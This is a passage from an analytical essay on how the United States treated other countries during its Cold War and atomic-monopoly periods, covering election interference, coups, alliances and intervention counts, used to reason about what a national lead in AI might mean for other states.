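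Several writers on AI have reached similar conclusions. In *The Manhattan Trap* (2024), Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argue that countries would race to build superintelligence for the decisive military advantage it might give them. But if it would give its owner that advantage, rivals have every reason to attack or sabotage the leader before it gets there. The winner's own citizens might also lose control of a government that no longer needed them. Katzke and Futerman conclude that the United States and China would each prefer joint restraint to a race, provided each could trust the other to stick to it.

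Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang rely on a balance of power instead of trust. They expect the great powers to deter one another from seeking an AI monopoly by threatening to sabotage the most dangerous projects, first with cyberattacks and, as a last resort, with strikes on data centres. They compare this to nuclear deterrence. It would work only if each side could see what the other was building and act in time, and a false alarm could start a war. Small countries would gain little protection, just as the nuclear balance did not protect Guatemala from the US-backed coup of 1954.

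In 2025, Rose Hadshar and William MacAskill of Forethought, a research organisation, proposed shared control of AI. Their model is Intelsat, the consortium that built the first global communications satellite system. The United States led it and began in 1964 with about 61 percent of the votes, but other countries invested and had a say, and by the early 1970s the United States had given up its majority. A country might accept such terms to gain partners and money, but the comparison with AI is limited because satellites didn't threaten any country's survival.

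The realist Kenneth Waltz thought that institutions last in their original form only while they serve the strong states that made them, and he cited Nixon's abandonment of Bretton Woods in 1971. By that reasoning, a treaty to share control of AI would hold only if the other members had chips, models or weapons of their own to fall back on. Mearsheimer, also a realist, thinks the United States should stay the strongest state and keep any equal from emerging, but be careful with its power, as Brooks and Wohlforth asked in 2002.

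Monteiro argued that the United States could keep its military lead only by letting rising powers' economies grow, even if one eventually became larger than its own, because a power whose growth is blocked has more reason to arm. Controls on advanced chip sales to China may slow its AI, but on his theory they also give Beijing a stronger motive to compete militarily.

The United States has been the only unrivalled power in modern history, and it was a rich democracy protected by two oceans. A single case isn't enough to separate the effects of its position from the effects of its character. A dictatorship with the same lead might have freed fewer countries than the United States did in 1991 and invaded more than it did in 2003. Even if Waltz is right that every country would be dangerous in that position, some could be much more dangerous than others.

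## Which countries were treated well, which badly, and why

Harry Truman signed the Marshall Plan into law in April 1948, and four years later he approved the first plot against Guatemala's elected president. The United States was far stronger than the countries involved both times, so its strength alone can't explain why it helped Western Europe and plotted against Guatemala's government.

### Six explanations

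Western Europe had almost everything that might have earned it good treatment. It was mostly democratic, it had industry, the Soviet army was nearby, American officials felt at home there, and American companies wanted to sell to it. This makes it hard to tell which of these advantages mattered, so countries with only some of them are more useful to study.

| Explanation | Who should have fared well | What would count against it |
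|---|---|---|
| Democracy | Elected governments | Interference in democracies, aid to dictators |
| Strategic value | Countries with industry, bases or a key location | Generosity to countries of little military use |
| Wealth | Rich countries | Generosity to poor countries |
| A rival patron | Countries that could turn to Moscow | Generosity where Moscow had no chance |
| Cultural or racial closeness | Peoples whom American officials saw as like themselves | Better treatment of distant peoples than of similar ones |
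| Business interests | Countries that welcomed American companies | Aid to governments that seized private industry |

Fear that a country might turn to Moscow led Washington to treat France generously and Guatemala violently. This fear can explain the difference in treatment only in combination with one of the other explanations.

### Interference in elections

American coups almost never targeted rich democracies, but American interference in elections often did. In *Partisan electoral interventions by the great powers* (2016), the political scientist Dov Levin compiled a list of such interference by both superpowers. He counted a case when Washington or Moscow deliberately tried to help or hurt one side in a national election abroad, and gave up or risked something significant to do it. Secret campaign money and public threats to cut off aid counted, but praise for a candidate did not.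 For the Soviet cases, he relied mainly on notes that Vasili Mitrokhin, a KGB archivist, smuggled to the West.

He found 117 interventions between 1946 and 2000, 81 by the United States and 36 by the Soviet Union or Russia. They took place in about one in nine of the period's 937 competitive elections, and nearly two thirds were still unknown to voters on election day. In 1953, for example, American agents drugged a candidate in the Philippines before a press conference, and the United States smuggled frozen meat into Chile to ease a shortage before the 1964 election.

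Being a democracy did little to protect a country from interference. Around 64 percent of the interventions by the two powers took place in full democracies, and Levin found no sign that either fragile or established democracies were more likely to be targeted. The United States interfered most often in Italy (eight times) and Japan (five), followed by Israel, Laos and Sri Lanka (four each). Several of these were close American friends, which may have made interference more likely, because the United States had more to lose from a change of government in an ally.

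American officials often justified such operations by pointing to Soviet ones. Levin found only seven elections in which the two powers backed opposite sides, although he searched specifically for them. The rivalry still influenced which parties Washington thought dangerous, but a Soviet operation seldom prompted an American one. Interference also continued after the Soviet Union collapsed. Levin (2025), in *Introducing PEIG 2.0*, extended the list to 2014 and found 37 percent more cases, some of them from the earlier period.

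Interference raised the favoured side's vote share by about three percentage points on average. That is enough to decide a close election, but it affects a country much less than a coup does.

### Italy in 1948

Italy's election of April 1948 shows how far the United States would go to influence a country it favoured. The Communists and Socialists ran together as the Popular Front against the governing Christian Democrats. The United States threatened to end aid, and joined Britain and France in supporting Italy's claim to the disputed city of Trieste. Levin told The Real News that the CIA sent in many campaign experts and gave the Christian Democrats about 10 million dollars, though other accounts give lower figures. Moscow backed the Popular Front, which makes this one of the seven double interventions.

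The Christian Democrats won by 48.5 percent to 31. Levin's average effect could not have reversed a lead of that size, but this operation was unusual and may have had a larger effect. The communist seizure of power in Czechoslovakia two months earlier had also frightened many Italians.

In March 1948 George Kennan, who ran the State Department's planning staff, suggested in a cable that Italy's government might do better to ban the Communist Party before the election. He expected the Communists to respond with civil war, which would give the United States grounds to reoccupy airfields in southern Italy. He accepted that the country might end up divided. His colleagues did not take his advice, but a National Security Council paper from the same month recommended giving money and arms to an anti-communist underground if the Communists came to power legally.

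Italy's democracy survived partly because Italians voted the way Washington wanted. The United States had a popular conservative party to support there, and American officials could get what they wanted with money and threats, so they never had to decide whether to accept a communist victory. In Guatemala the United States had no such party to support, and Árbenz had won by a wide margin.

The interference also harmed Italians. According to HKU Bulletin's *When Foreign Governments Meddle in Elections*, Levin has found that such interference can increase domestic terrorism, and he gives Italy as an example.

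### Wealth, industry and bases

Wealth is the easiest explanation to reject. The economic historian Angus Maddison estimated that Japan's income per person in 1950 was lower than Guatemala's and about half of Chile's. But Japan had been a great industrial power and could become one again. In 1948 Kennan listed five centres of industrial and military strength that mattered to American security: the United States, Britain, the German-speaking heart of Europe, the Soviet Union and Japan. American policy was to keep Britain, German-speaking Europe and Japan out of Soviet hands. Guatemala had no comparable strength, so Washington risked little by mistreating it.

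Spain and Yugoslavia help to separate the effect of strategic value from that of democracy. Francisco Franco's Spain, a dictatorship, got nothing from the Marshall Plan. In 1953 Franco let the United States build bases in Spain, and over the next ten years the country received more than a billion dollars in aid without becoming any more democratic. Yugoslavia was a communist dictatorship, but after its leader, Josip Broz Tito, broke with Stalin in 1948, the United States sent it food, money and eventually weapons.

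A country's strategic value could also change suddenly. American military chiefs thought in 1947 that South Korea was hardly worth holding, and in January 1950 Secretary of State Dean Acheson left it outside the line he said American forces would defend. After North Korea invaded that June, the United States fought for three years to save it.

The Philippines, a former American colony, fits this explanation less well. It had bases, an elected government and a record of fighting beside American soldiers against Japan. Yet in 1946 Congress made large war-damage payments conditional on a trade law that required Filipinos to amend their constitution to give Americans equal rights to the country's natural resources. Washington also attached conditions to Marshall aid, but none like that, so even West Germany, a recent enemy, got better terms than the Philippines.

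### One alliance in Europe, separate ones in Asia

In East Asia the United States signed separate security treaties with the Philippines and Japan in 1951, South Korea in 1953 and Taiwan in 1954, rather than forming a collective alliance like NATO. The treaties did not commit these countries to defend one another, and each had to bargain with Washington by itself.

Christopher Hemmer and Peter Katzenstein give three reasons in *Why is There No NATO in Asia?*, starting with two practical ones. American officials expected Britain and France to become great powers again and so treated them as partners, but expected nothing similar of Southeast Asia. The dangers also differed, and a joint command is more useful against a Soviet army crossing the German border than against guerrillas. The Southeast Asia Treaty Organization, which the United States founded with seven other countries in 1954, never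 had a joint command.

Their third reason is identity. American officials saw Europeans as fairly equal members of their own community and Asians as outsiders who were in some ways inferior. The practical reasons look incomplete in Japan's case, because officials expected it to recover its strength and still gave it a worse treaty than West Germany's.

Acharya (2005), in *Why Is There No NATO in Asia?*, objects that this leaves out what Asians wanted. In his account, Asian leaders developed a norm against collective defence. At the Bandung conference in 1955, for example, 29 Asian and African governments agreed to avoid defence pacts that served the interests of big powers. This norm explains India's and Indonesia's positions well, but not why Washington turned down the Pacific pact that the leaders of the Philippines, South Korea and Nationalist China proposed in 1949. Europeans had made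 a similar request a year earlier, and the United States joined them in NATO.

The political scientist Victor Cha offers another explanation, that Washington wanted control over its allies. South Korea's Syngman Rhee wanted to reunite Korea by force and Chiang Kai-shek wanted to retake mainland China, and each might have dragged the United States into a war. Washington could restrain a small ally more easily in a two-country treaty than in a large alliance. Hatch (2021) argues that culture and power work together here, and that Asian leaders were not puppets but had little autonomy on the most contentious issues. That seems about right. Control accounts for the treaties with Rhee and Chiang, while prejudice helps to explain why so few people in Washington thought the arrangement needed changing.

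### Business interests

American companies had a stake in Guatemalan land, Iranian oil and Chilean copper. *Commercial Imperialism?* (Berger, Easterly and colleagues, 2013) tests whether American exporters gained from CIA interventions more generally, using data on 166 countries from 1947 to 1989. It records, for each year, whether the CIA had installed a country's leader or was secretly helping to keep him in power, and finds this in 51 countries. In Chile, this was the case from 1964 to 1970 and from 1973 to 1988, but not under Allende. The paper then compares each country's trade in those years with its trade in other years, adjusting for changes that affected all countries.

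Countries imported roughly 30 percent more from the United States under CIA-backed leaders. Their total imports did not rise, so American goods were replacing other countries' goods. Their exports to the United States did not rise either. The increase in American imports was largest in products that American firms were relatively bad at making, and in countries where the government was a large part of the economy. Berger and colleagues conclude that friendly governments were choosing to buy American goods. Extra American aid and loans could explain at most 16 percent of the effect.

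Later work makes the finding less secure. *Robustness Report on "Commercial Imperialism?"* (Campbell, Brodeur and colleagues, 2024) reproduced the results, then reran them with other controls and without outliers. The effect pointed the same way and was statistically significant at the usual 5 percent level in only 17 percent of these checks, though 58 percent passed a looser 10 percent test. *CIA Interventions, Tariff Changes, and Trade During the Cold War* (Ćorić, 2016) confirmed most of the results with different data but found that tariff changes unrelated to the CIA could also explain the rise in imports. American exporters probably did gain, but the size of the gain is uncertain. Even a solid result would show how Washington used its influence but not why it had sought it.

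Land reform is a better test of motive, but it still cannot separate commercial motives from Cold War ones. American officials promoted it in Japan, South Korea and Taiwan in the late 1940s and early 1950s, but in 1954 the CIA helped to overthrow Árbenz, who had carried out land reform in Guatemala. The Asian reforms took land from Japanese owners and local landlords, whereas Guatemala's took it from an American company. However, anti-communist governments ran the Asian reforms, while communists had helped to design Guatemala's.

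Bolivia's experience suggests that a poor, distant country could seize private industry and still be treated well if it hurt few American owners and sided with the United States. Revolutionaries took power there in 1952, nationalised the three largest tin companies and broke up the big estates. Eisenhower, who was preparing the Guatemalan coup, sent them aid, and Bolivia soon received more of it per person than any other Latin American country. American companies had little property there, and the new leaders promised compensation and persuaded Washington that they would keep their distance from the communists.

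### What happened to democracy afterwards

If Washington had mostly been protecting democracy, the countries where it interfered should have become more democratic, or at least done better than those where Moscow interfered. *Superpower Interventions and Their Consequences for Democracy* (Easterly, Satyanath and Berger, 2008) tested this on 127 countries by checking whether a superpower's intervention to install or prop up a leader in one five-year period was followed by less democracy in the next.

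Superpowers might have intervened in countries that were already heading for dictatorship, so Easterly and colleagues used two geographic factors that should have affected where the superpowers intervened without otherwise affecting democracy. The United States was less likely to intervene close to Moscow, and the Soviet Union was less likely to intervene in the area Washington regarded as its own in May 1945. American interventions lowered later democracy by an estimated 36 percent and Soviet ones by 33 percent, a difference too small to be meaningful.

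The American effect was weaker under a different measure of democracy, based on experts' judgments. Distance from Moscow is also an imperfect tool, since the countries furthest away include most of Latin America, where the United States had other kinds of influence. A later version, *Do superpower interventions have short and long term consequences for democracy?* (Berger, Corvalan and colleagues, 2013), found that the American effect was robust and that the Soviet one was similar in size but less certain. The damage faded once an intervention ended, so how much democracy a country lost depended heavily on how long the intervention lasted.

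*Forced to Be Free?* (Downes and Monten 2013) covers only cases in which a foreign government removed another country's leader by force or threat. It compares the targets in seventy such cases from the twentieth century with similar countries left alone. On average, the targets became hardly any more democratic. Removing a leader and leaving the rest of the system in place worked worst. Sponsoring elections and building institutions helped only in countries that were already fairly rich and homogeneous, or had governed themselves democratically before. *Why Foreign-Imposed Regime Change Is Rarely a Path to Democracy*, International Security's summary of the research, adds that the United States did no better than other democracies, and democracies did no better than dictatorships.

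West Germany and Japan met most of these conditions, but Afghanistan and Iraq did not. The poor, weak countries whose governments are easiest to overthrow are also the least likely to become democracies afterwards. Downes (2023) finds in *Catastrophic Success* that regime change also makes civil war more likely.

In *Article Review 26* (2014), the political scientist Mark Peceny accepts most of this but thinks the cases leave out countries where the United States kept an authoritarian ally in place and pushed it to reform, such as the Philippines in the 1950s and El Salvador in the 1980s. Adding these might make American efforts look better, though adding failed attempts at regime change would have the opposite effect.

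### South Korea and Taiwan

The most important authoritarian allies of this kind were South Korea and Taiwan. Both are now rich democracies, and people who defend the American record often cite them.

About 36,000 Americans died in the Korean War. For most of the next 34 years the United States protected dictators in Seoul and pressured them only intermittently. In 1960, after police shot protesters, the American ambassador pressed President Syngman Rhee, who resigned. General Park Chung-hee took power in a coup the next year, and the Kennedy administration forced him to hold an election in 1963 by threatening to withhold aid. When Park gave himself almost unlimited power in 1972, Washington did little.

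In May 1980 South Korean paratroopers killed about two hundred people, and perhaps many more, while putting down an uprising in the city of Gwangju. The American general commanding the two countries' joint forces agreed to release a Korean division that helped retake the city. In February 1981 President Ronald Reagan received the man responsible for the killings, General Chun Doo-hwan, at the White House. In exchange for the visit, Chun had spared the life of Kim Dae-jung, an opposition leader who had been sentenced to death.

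In June 1987 millions of South Koreans demonstrated for a direct presidential election, and Chun prepared to send in the army. This time Reagan wrote to him urging restraint, and the ambassador, James Lilley, delivered the letter and warned against martial law. Chun did not send in the army, and on 29 June his chosen successor conceded a direct election. South Koreans won their democracy themselves, but the American warning and the Olympic Games due in Seoul the next year made it riskier for Chun to stop them by force.

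Taiwan was under martial law from 1949 to 1987. American aid helped pay for its land reform and early industry, and for decades the US government said little about its political prisoners. American pressure grew after President Jimmy Carter ended diplomatic relations in 1979, because Taiwan then depended on Congress for weapons. In 1984 gangsters working with Taiwan's military intelligence murdered Henry Liu, a critic of the ruling family, at his home in California, and members of Congress threatened to stop arms sales to Taiwan. Two years later President Chiang Ching-kuo let an opposition party form, and in 1987 he lifted martial law. He also faced pressure at home from a growing middle class and a persistent opposition movement.

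The United States contributed protection, aid and an open market over several decades, then useful pressure at the end. None of this was part of a plan for democracy. Washington invested so much in both places because they were on the front line against communism, and the prosperity that followed created many of the people who later demanded elections. The United States invested far less in Guatemalans and put far less pressure on their dictators.

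### The Soviet Union on the same measures

These studies allow a direct comparison with the rival that defenders of American power usually have in mind.

| Measure | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| Interventions in elections, 1946 to 2000 (Levin) | 81 | 36, including Russia after 1991 |
| Most frequent target (Levin) | Italy, 8 | West Germany, 5 |
| Countries where its secret service installed or kept a leader, 1947 to 1989 (Berger and colleagues) | 51 | 25 |
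| Fall in democracy over the next five years (Easterly and colleagues) | 36% | 33% |

By these numbers the United States interfered more than the Soviet Union and did about as much harm each time. But the measures miss the worst of Soviet conduct. Moscow had no need to influence elections in Poland or Hungary, because it did not allow competitive ones. Easterly and colleagues also measure democracy after allowing for its level during the intervention itself, so most of the immediate damage, like the end of democracy in Czechoslovakia in 1948, falls outside their estimate. (The same is true of Guatemala in 1954.)

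The United States treated the European countries in its sphere far better than the Soviet Union treated those in its own. Soviet troops killed about 2,500 Hungarians in 1956 and occupied Czechoslovakia in 1968. The economist Paul Marer estimated that the Soviet Union took about $14 billion worth of goods and equipment out of Eastern Europe in the first decade after the war, roughly what the United States put into Western Europe. The flow later reversed, and by the 1970s the Soviet Union was selling its allies cheap oil. North Korea's history since 1953 shows a similar gap in Asia.

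Outside those regions, the two superpowers' records are much more similar. Each fought a long war in a poor country, the United States in Vietnam and the Soviet Union in Afghanistan, and each war probably killed a million or more people. Both also adjusted their behaviour according to how much a country could help or harm them. Finland, which had fought the Soviet Union hard, kept its own elections. Moscow interfered in four of them, but it returned a military base near Helsinki before the 1956 election.

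### When the United States needs allies less

Strategic value explains more of these cases than any other factor. It explains why Washington treated Japan, Spain, Yugoslavia and, after 1950, South Korea well, and why it worried so little about wrecking Guatemala. A large AI lead would make other countries less useful to the United States. If American AI could replace much of what allies now supply in soldiers, factories, intelligence and scientists, Washington would have less reason to treat most of them well. The countries that supply its chips would stay valuable until the United States could make its own.

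A rival patron would also matter less, as Monteiro's theory of a world with one great power suggests. If China fell far behind in AI, poor countries would find it much harder to play one side against the other as Tito did. Washington would also have less reason to fear them, and without that fear some of the Cold War coups might not have happened. But this is only limited reassurance, since election interference continued after the Soviet Union collapsed, according to Levin's later data.

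Cultural closeness would still matter if the balance of power changed, but it would help Britain or Australia more than Indonesia or Nigeria. Business interests would still matter too. If Berger and colleagues are right that dependent governments bought American goods they would not otherwise have chosen, governments that depend on American AI could face similar pressure over what they buy and from whom.

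The remaining possible explanation is democracy, on which many advocates of an American lead rely. The elected governments of Italy and Japan fared far better than Árbenz's in Guatemala, but they also had industry, bases and conservative parties that kept winning. Few elected governments in the record had nothing the United States needed, opposed it on something important, and were left alone.

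## Whether the United States grew more or less restrained as its lead grew

If the United States treats other countries well mainly when it needs them, it should have behaved worse whenever it needed them less. Its need for them fell quickly twice, when it gained its four-year atomic monopoly in 1945 and when the Soviet Union broke up in 1991. The atomic monopoly is the closer precedent for a sudden lead in AI, if AI can produce one, because it came from a new technology rather than a rival's collapse.

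### The offer to give up the bomb

In December 1945 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union agreed to set up a United Nations commission on atomic energy. In March 1946 a committee under Dean Acheson, then under secretary of state, and David Lilienthal, who had run a federal power agency, recommended a radical plan for the United States to propose to the commission. The plan's main author was J. Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who had directed the Los Alamos laboratory. As *The Race to Nonproliferation* (Summerscales, 2026) describes it, an international authority would control every uranium and thorium mine, oversee all nuclear plants, look for secret bomb programmes and license peaceful uses. It would also do advanced research so that it could recognise new dangers. The United States would eventually give up its bombs, and there would be no atomic secrets left.

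President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the plan, and Baruch made it tougher. Under the version he presented on 14 June 1946, countries that broke the rules would face sanctions that no permanent member of the Security Council could veto, and the United States would start destroying its bombs only after the controls were in place. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed banning and destroying all atomic weapons before setting up controls. In July, while the talks continued, the US Navy exploded two atomic bombs at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific to test their effect on ships. The commission approved Baruch's proposals on 31 December, with the Soviet Union abstaining, but Soviet opposition in the Security Council kept them from going further.

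Either plan would have left one side exposed. Baruch's would have required the Soviet Union to stop its programme and admit foreign inspectors while the United States still had bombs. Gromyko's would have required the United States to disarm without knowing whether the Soviet Union was secretly building bombs, which it was. OSTI, the US Energy Department's information office, explains in its history of the talks that American troops were going home quickly and Soviet troops were not, so Washington would not give up the bomb until adequate controls were in place. Truman told Baruch that they should not "throw away our gun" until they were sure nobody else could arm.

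The Carnegie Endowment (2005) emphasises Stalin's refusal to accept any plan that might lock in the American advantage, even briefly. Soviet documents in the University of Maryland Digital Archive's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy* show that Stalin and his foreign minister Vyacheslav Molotov followed the talks closely but may not have thought an agreement possible or desirable. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, conclude that there were more than enough causes for the talks to fail. By mid-1946 the American government had also lost whatever hope it had of an agreement. Oppenheimer later called the Baruch Plan a negotiating position rather than a basis for agreement, and complained that Washington had never taken the matter up directly with the Soviet leadership.

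I think the episode counts as restraint only in part. Influential people in the only country with the bomb seriously considered giving it up, which Zaidi and Dafoe rightly treat as rare. But the version that reached the United Nations asked the Soviet Union to make concessions first, and the United States gave up little by proposing it once officials expected a refusal.

### Cutting off Britain

Britain started the first concerted bomb programme, then moved its scientists into the American one as a junior partner. In the Quebec Agreement of 1943, Roosevelt and Churchill promised that neither country would use the bomb against anyone without the other's consent. A year later they agreed to continue cooperating after the war, and in November 1945 Truman signed a short memorandum in favour of "full and effective cooperation".

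Congress knew nothing of the wartime agreements with Britain. In August 1946 Truman signed the Atomic Energy Act, known as the McMahon Act after its Senate sponsor. It put nuclear technology under a civilian commission and barred the government from sharing its secrets with any other country, Britain included. The worst breaches carried the death penalty. Brien McMahon later told Churchill that Congress would not have passed the law in that form had it known about the Quebec Agreement. The arrest that March of Alan Nunn May, a British physicist who had passed secrets to the Soviet Union, had also hurt Britain's case.

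In January 1947 a small group of British ministers secretly decided to build an atomic bomb. American senators who learned of the Quebec Agreement that year were appalled that Britain had a say over the use of American weapons. In January 1948, when it badly needed Marshall aid, Britain gave up its right of consent and let the Americans take two years' output of uranium from the Belgian Congo in return for limited technical information. Britain tested its own bomb in 1952, but full cooperation resumed only in 1958, after it had also tested a hydrogen bomb and had something to trade.

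Ikenberry argues that democracies' promises can be trusted because they are debated openly. Secrecy about the bomb kept Congress from debating the promise, and Congress then broke it without knowing it had been made. Advanced AI is likely to involve a good deal of secrecy too. The atomic monopoly also made Washington less generous to its closest ally in the same summer that it publicly offered to share control with everyone.

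### Preventive war

Some people wanted to use the nuclear monopoly before it ended. In 1946 the philosopher Bertrand Russell, usually a pacifist, wrote that the West should risk war to make Moscow join an international authority, and he expected Moscow to give in. Hendrycks and colleagues cite him as having proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, but his 1946 proposal was closer to an ultimatum. In April 1948 Churchill, by then leader of the opposition, told the American ambassador in London that the Soviets should leave Berlin and eastern Germany or see their cities destroyed.

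General Leslie Groves, who had run the bomb project, wrote in January 1946 that a "ruthlessly realistic" United States would destroy any unfriendly country's capacity to build the bomb before that country became a danger. Neither Truman nor his cabinet adopted this policy. The idea became more popular after the Soviet test of 1949, when the American lead was still large but plainly temporary. In August 1950 the Navy secretary, Francis Matthews, said in a speech that Americans should be willing to become "aggressors for peace". The White House disowned him, and Truman said on the radio that preventive war was "the weapon of dictators". The Air Force also suspended a general who had boasted to a reporter that he could wipe out the Soviet atomic sites in a week.

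NSC 68, the secret strategy paper that Truman's advisers wrote in the spring of 1950, rejected a surprise attack on the Soviet Union because many Americans would find it repugnant and because it probably would not work. The paper judged that the Soviet Union could lose many of its cities and still take most of Europe and Asia. In 1953, Eisenhower wondered in a memorandum whether duty to future generations might require starting a war at the best available moment. His official policy ruled out such a war the following year.

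### The Berlin blockade

In June 1948 the Soviet Union closed the roads, railways and canals to the western sectors of Berlin, in a dispute over a new West German currency. The American military governor, General Lucius Clay, wanted to send an armed convoy through. Truman chose to supply more than two million people by air instead. The British and Americans flew about 278,000 flights, carrying 2.3 million tons of coal, food and other supplies, and Stalin lifted the blockade in May 1949.

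In July 1948 Washington sent 60 B-29s, the type of bomber that had destroyed Hiroshima, to Britain and let the newspapers infer that they could carry atomic bombs. The Air Force had not adapted these planes to do so. Moscow may well have known this, since Donald Maclean, a Soviet spy, was handling atomic matters at the British embassy in Washington. That month Truman also refused to transfer the atomic bombs from the civilian commission to the armed forces. He said the bomb was "used to wipe out women and children and unarmed people". But in September he told his advisers that he would use it if he had to.

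The American nuclear monopoly did not deter Stalin from blockading Berlin in June 1948, or from backing the communist takeover in Czechoslovakia four months earlier. It may have discouraged him from shooting down the airlift planes. Washington did not try to use the monopoly to gain more than it had held before.

### Why Washington did not dictate terms

In the early years the United States couldn't have dictated terms. Summerscales writes that only a handful of warheads existed when Baruch made his offer. The stockpile was about nine bombs in mid-1946, 13 a year later and 50 during the Berlin crisis, when about 30 aircraft could carry them. A team needed about two days to assemble each bomb. In May 1949 a military review estimated that an attack on 70 Soviet cities would kill up to 2.7 million people and cut Soviet industry by about a third, but would not stop the Soviet army from overrunning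 Western Europe.

The Soviet army was the second obstacle to all-out war. *Dying by the Sword* (Toft and Kushi, 2023), a history of American interventions, cites George Kennan's warning that such a war would fail because the Americans had demobilised while Soviet troops stood within reach of Paris. The fear of losing allies was another obstacle. American bombers needed British bases, and the allies' cities would have been the battlefield, so Washington could not have fought such a war against their wishes.

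Truman refused on moral grounds to start an atomic war, but his objection was narrow. He had ordered the attacks on Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and American war plans still assumed the bombing of cities. The belief that the American lead would last also made restraint easy. Groves had expected the Soviet Union to need as long as 20 years to build a bomb, and in the summer of 1949 the CIA still thought 1953 the most likely date. Officials who expect to be ahead for years have little reason to attack now. They also have little reason to make concessions, which may help explain the terms that Baruch and Congress set.

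The years after the United States lost its nuclear monopoly help show whether it held back by choice or because it lacked the means to attack. By 1953 it had more than a thousand warheads, and the Soviet Union had perhaps a tenth as many, with few ways to deliver them to American cities. Truman and Eisenhower still declined to attack. Lack of means explains most of the restraint in 1946 and much of it in 1948, but less with each year after that. Even then the choice wasn't entirely free, because Soviet forces could have devastated Western Europe in response.

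### Whether to strike China in the 1960s

China was a clearer test, because it had no atomic bomb in early 1964 and the United States had almost 30,000 warheads. China had also quarrelled with the Soviet Union, so Moscow was less likely to defend it. In 1963 the Joint Chiefs of Staff studied ways to stop the Chinese programme, including air attack. That July President Kennedy had his envoy in Moscow, Averell Harriman, sound out the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, on whether he would act against the programme or accept American action. Khrushchev wasn't interested.

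A State Department study in April 1964 found that a few Chinese bombs would change the military balance very little, while an unprovoked strike would do political damage and might miss some of China's nuclear plants. On 15 September, President Johnson's senior advisers agreed that they would rather let China test than attack without provocation at that time. They left open destroying the plants if war broke out for some other reason. China tested its bomb on 16 October, less than three weeks before the American presidential election.

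The United States had ample means to strike but held back, for reasons more practical than moral. Officials decided that the danger was tolerable and that a strike might not succeed. Washington had not always been so careful with China. In March 1955, during a crisis over islands held by Taiwan, Eisenhower said publicly that he saw no reason not to use atomic weapons "just exactly as you would use a bullet". In 2003, with no rival to worry about, the United States did fight a preventive war, against a country whose weapons programmes were far less advanced than China's had been.

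### Counting interventions

The atomic years are only one episode. To compare whole periods, Kushi and Monica Duffy Toft built a dataset of American interventions from 1776 to 2019. *Introducing the Military Intervention Project* (Kushi and Toft 2023) defines an intervention as a threat, display or direct use of American force against another state or foreign actor. Each case needs at least three scholarly sources, and the dataset has about twice as many cases as the leading earlier one. Kushi and Toft present the wars against American Indian nations and the drone campaigns separately.

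They count 392 interventions, more than half of them since the Second World War. Tufts Now (2023), their university's magazine, gives 393, with 114 of them after 1989. The review *Empire by Numbers* (2025), whose author is fiercely critical of American policy, reports the yearly rates from their book.

| Period | New interventions per year |
|---|---|
| 1776 to 1945 | 1 to 1.5 |
| Cold War | Nearly 2.5 |
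| After the Cold War | 4.6 |
| Since 2001 | 3.6 |

The figure of 4.6 interventions a year can only describe the 1990s, because the 114 interventions over the thirty years to 2019 average 3.8 a year. So interventions peaked in the decade before the attacks of 11 September 2001, which makes it hard to blame the rise on the war on terror.

The interventions also became more violent. According to Toft, displays of force, such as sending an aircraft carrier, were more common than the use of force for most of American history, but recently the use of force has become more common. Responsible Statecraft's *post-9/11 era one of the most militarily aggressive in US history* (2022) reports that the United States was about as hostile as its rivals until the end of the Cold War, after which it became more hostile and they became less so.

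Hägerdal, Kushi and Toft (2025), in *Unipolarity and the increasing frequency of US military intervention*, tested whether the rise in US interventions could be explained by earlier patterns. In their time-series model, which predicts each year's interventions partly from those of earlier years, the end of the Cold War made a further, statistically significant difference. Like Wohlforth, they do not conclude that the world as a whole became more violent.

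### What the counts hide

The totals depend heavily on the source. Toft (2017) used a Congressional Research Service list and found 46 interventions from 1948 to 1991 and 188 from 1992 to 2017. The rate rose from about one a year to about seven, a far steeper increase than in her own later dataset. The list was never meant for this purpose. Plagakis, in *Instances of Use of United States Armed Forces Abroad, 1798-2023*, warns that the cases differ greatly in size, purpose, amount of fighting and legal authority. Many entries since 1980 summarise reports that presidents send to Congress under a 1973 law, and these often cover continuing deployments with NATO or the United Nations. Part of the increase therefore comes from more reporting.

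Kushi and Toft's dataset avoids that problem, but it counts the Vietnam War and a naval show of force as one intervention each. The Korean and Vietnam wars together killed several million people, far more than all the American wars since 1991, so the Cold War was the worse period if judged by deaths. In *Characteristics of Successful Military Interventions*, a briefing from the research organisation RAND, Kavanagh and Frederick (2019) set a minimum size of 100 person-years of troops for ground operations and a carrier group or its equivalent for naval ones. They found only 145 interventions between 1898 and 2016.

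A count of interventions also includes both attacks and troops sent to defend a friendly government at its request. *The Past, Present, and Future of U.S. Ground Interventions* (Kavanagh, Frederick and colleagues, 2017) found that the United States was more likely to send ground troops when it had a closer relationship with the country concerned. RAND's figures also show that most American goals during the Cold War served fairly narrow national interests, while helping the country's own government or people became a much more common goal afterwards. Such help can still go badly, as it did in Somalia in 1993.

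The United States also acted alone less often. *Empire by Numbers* reports that more than 75 percent of its interventions before the end of the Cold War were unilateral, compared with 57.7 percent after 1990. During the Cold War, a Soviet or American veto usually kept the Security Council from authorising force. Once the vetoes stopped, the Council approved American-led operations in Kuwait, Somalia and Haiti within four years. The United States intervened more often, but with more partners and more legal authority, so it did not obviously become less restrained. However, a UN mandate is weaker evidence of consent when other powers cannot easily refuse, and the partners did not stop the largest war of the period.

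### Growing strong after 1895

People who defend an American lead answer the charge that the United States attacks other countries more often than China does by arguing that countries often look peaceful while they are weak and change once they are strong. Their example is the United States itself. In 1895 it made more industrial goods than any other country but had an army of fewer than 30,000 men, and few Europeans worried about it. That year its secretary of state told Britain, in a dispute over Venezuela's border, that the United States was "practically sovereign on this continent". Three years later it defeated Spain in under four months, took Puerto Rico, Guam and the Philippines, occupied Cuba and annexed Hawaii.

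Filipinos who had been fighting Spain for independence then fought the Americans. Tens of thousands died, and many more counting deaths from disease. On the island of Samar, a general ordered his men to make the interior a "howling wilderness". American marines later occupied Nicaragua, Haiti and the Dominican Republic for years at a time. In Kushi and Toft's data, 1868 to 1917 is one of the two most active periods of American military intervention.

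The example supports the argument less well than it seems to, because the United States had not been peaceful while it was weak. It took about half of Mexico's territory in the 1840s and fought Indian nations across the continent for most of the century. The change in the 1890s was that it could act farther from home, which is also the most plausible worry about China.

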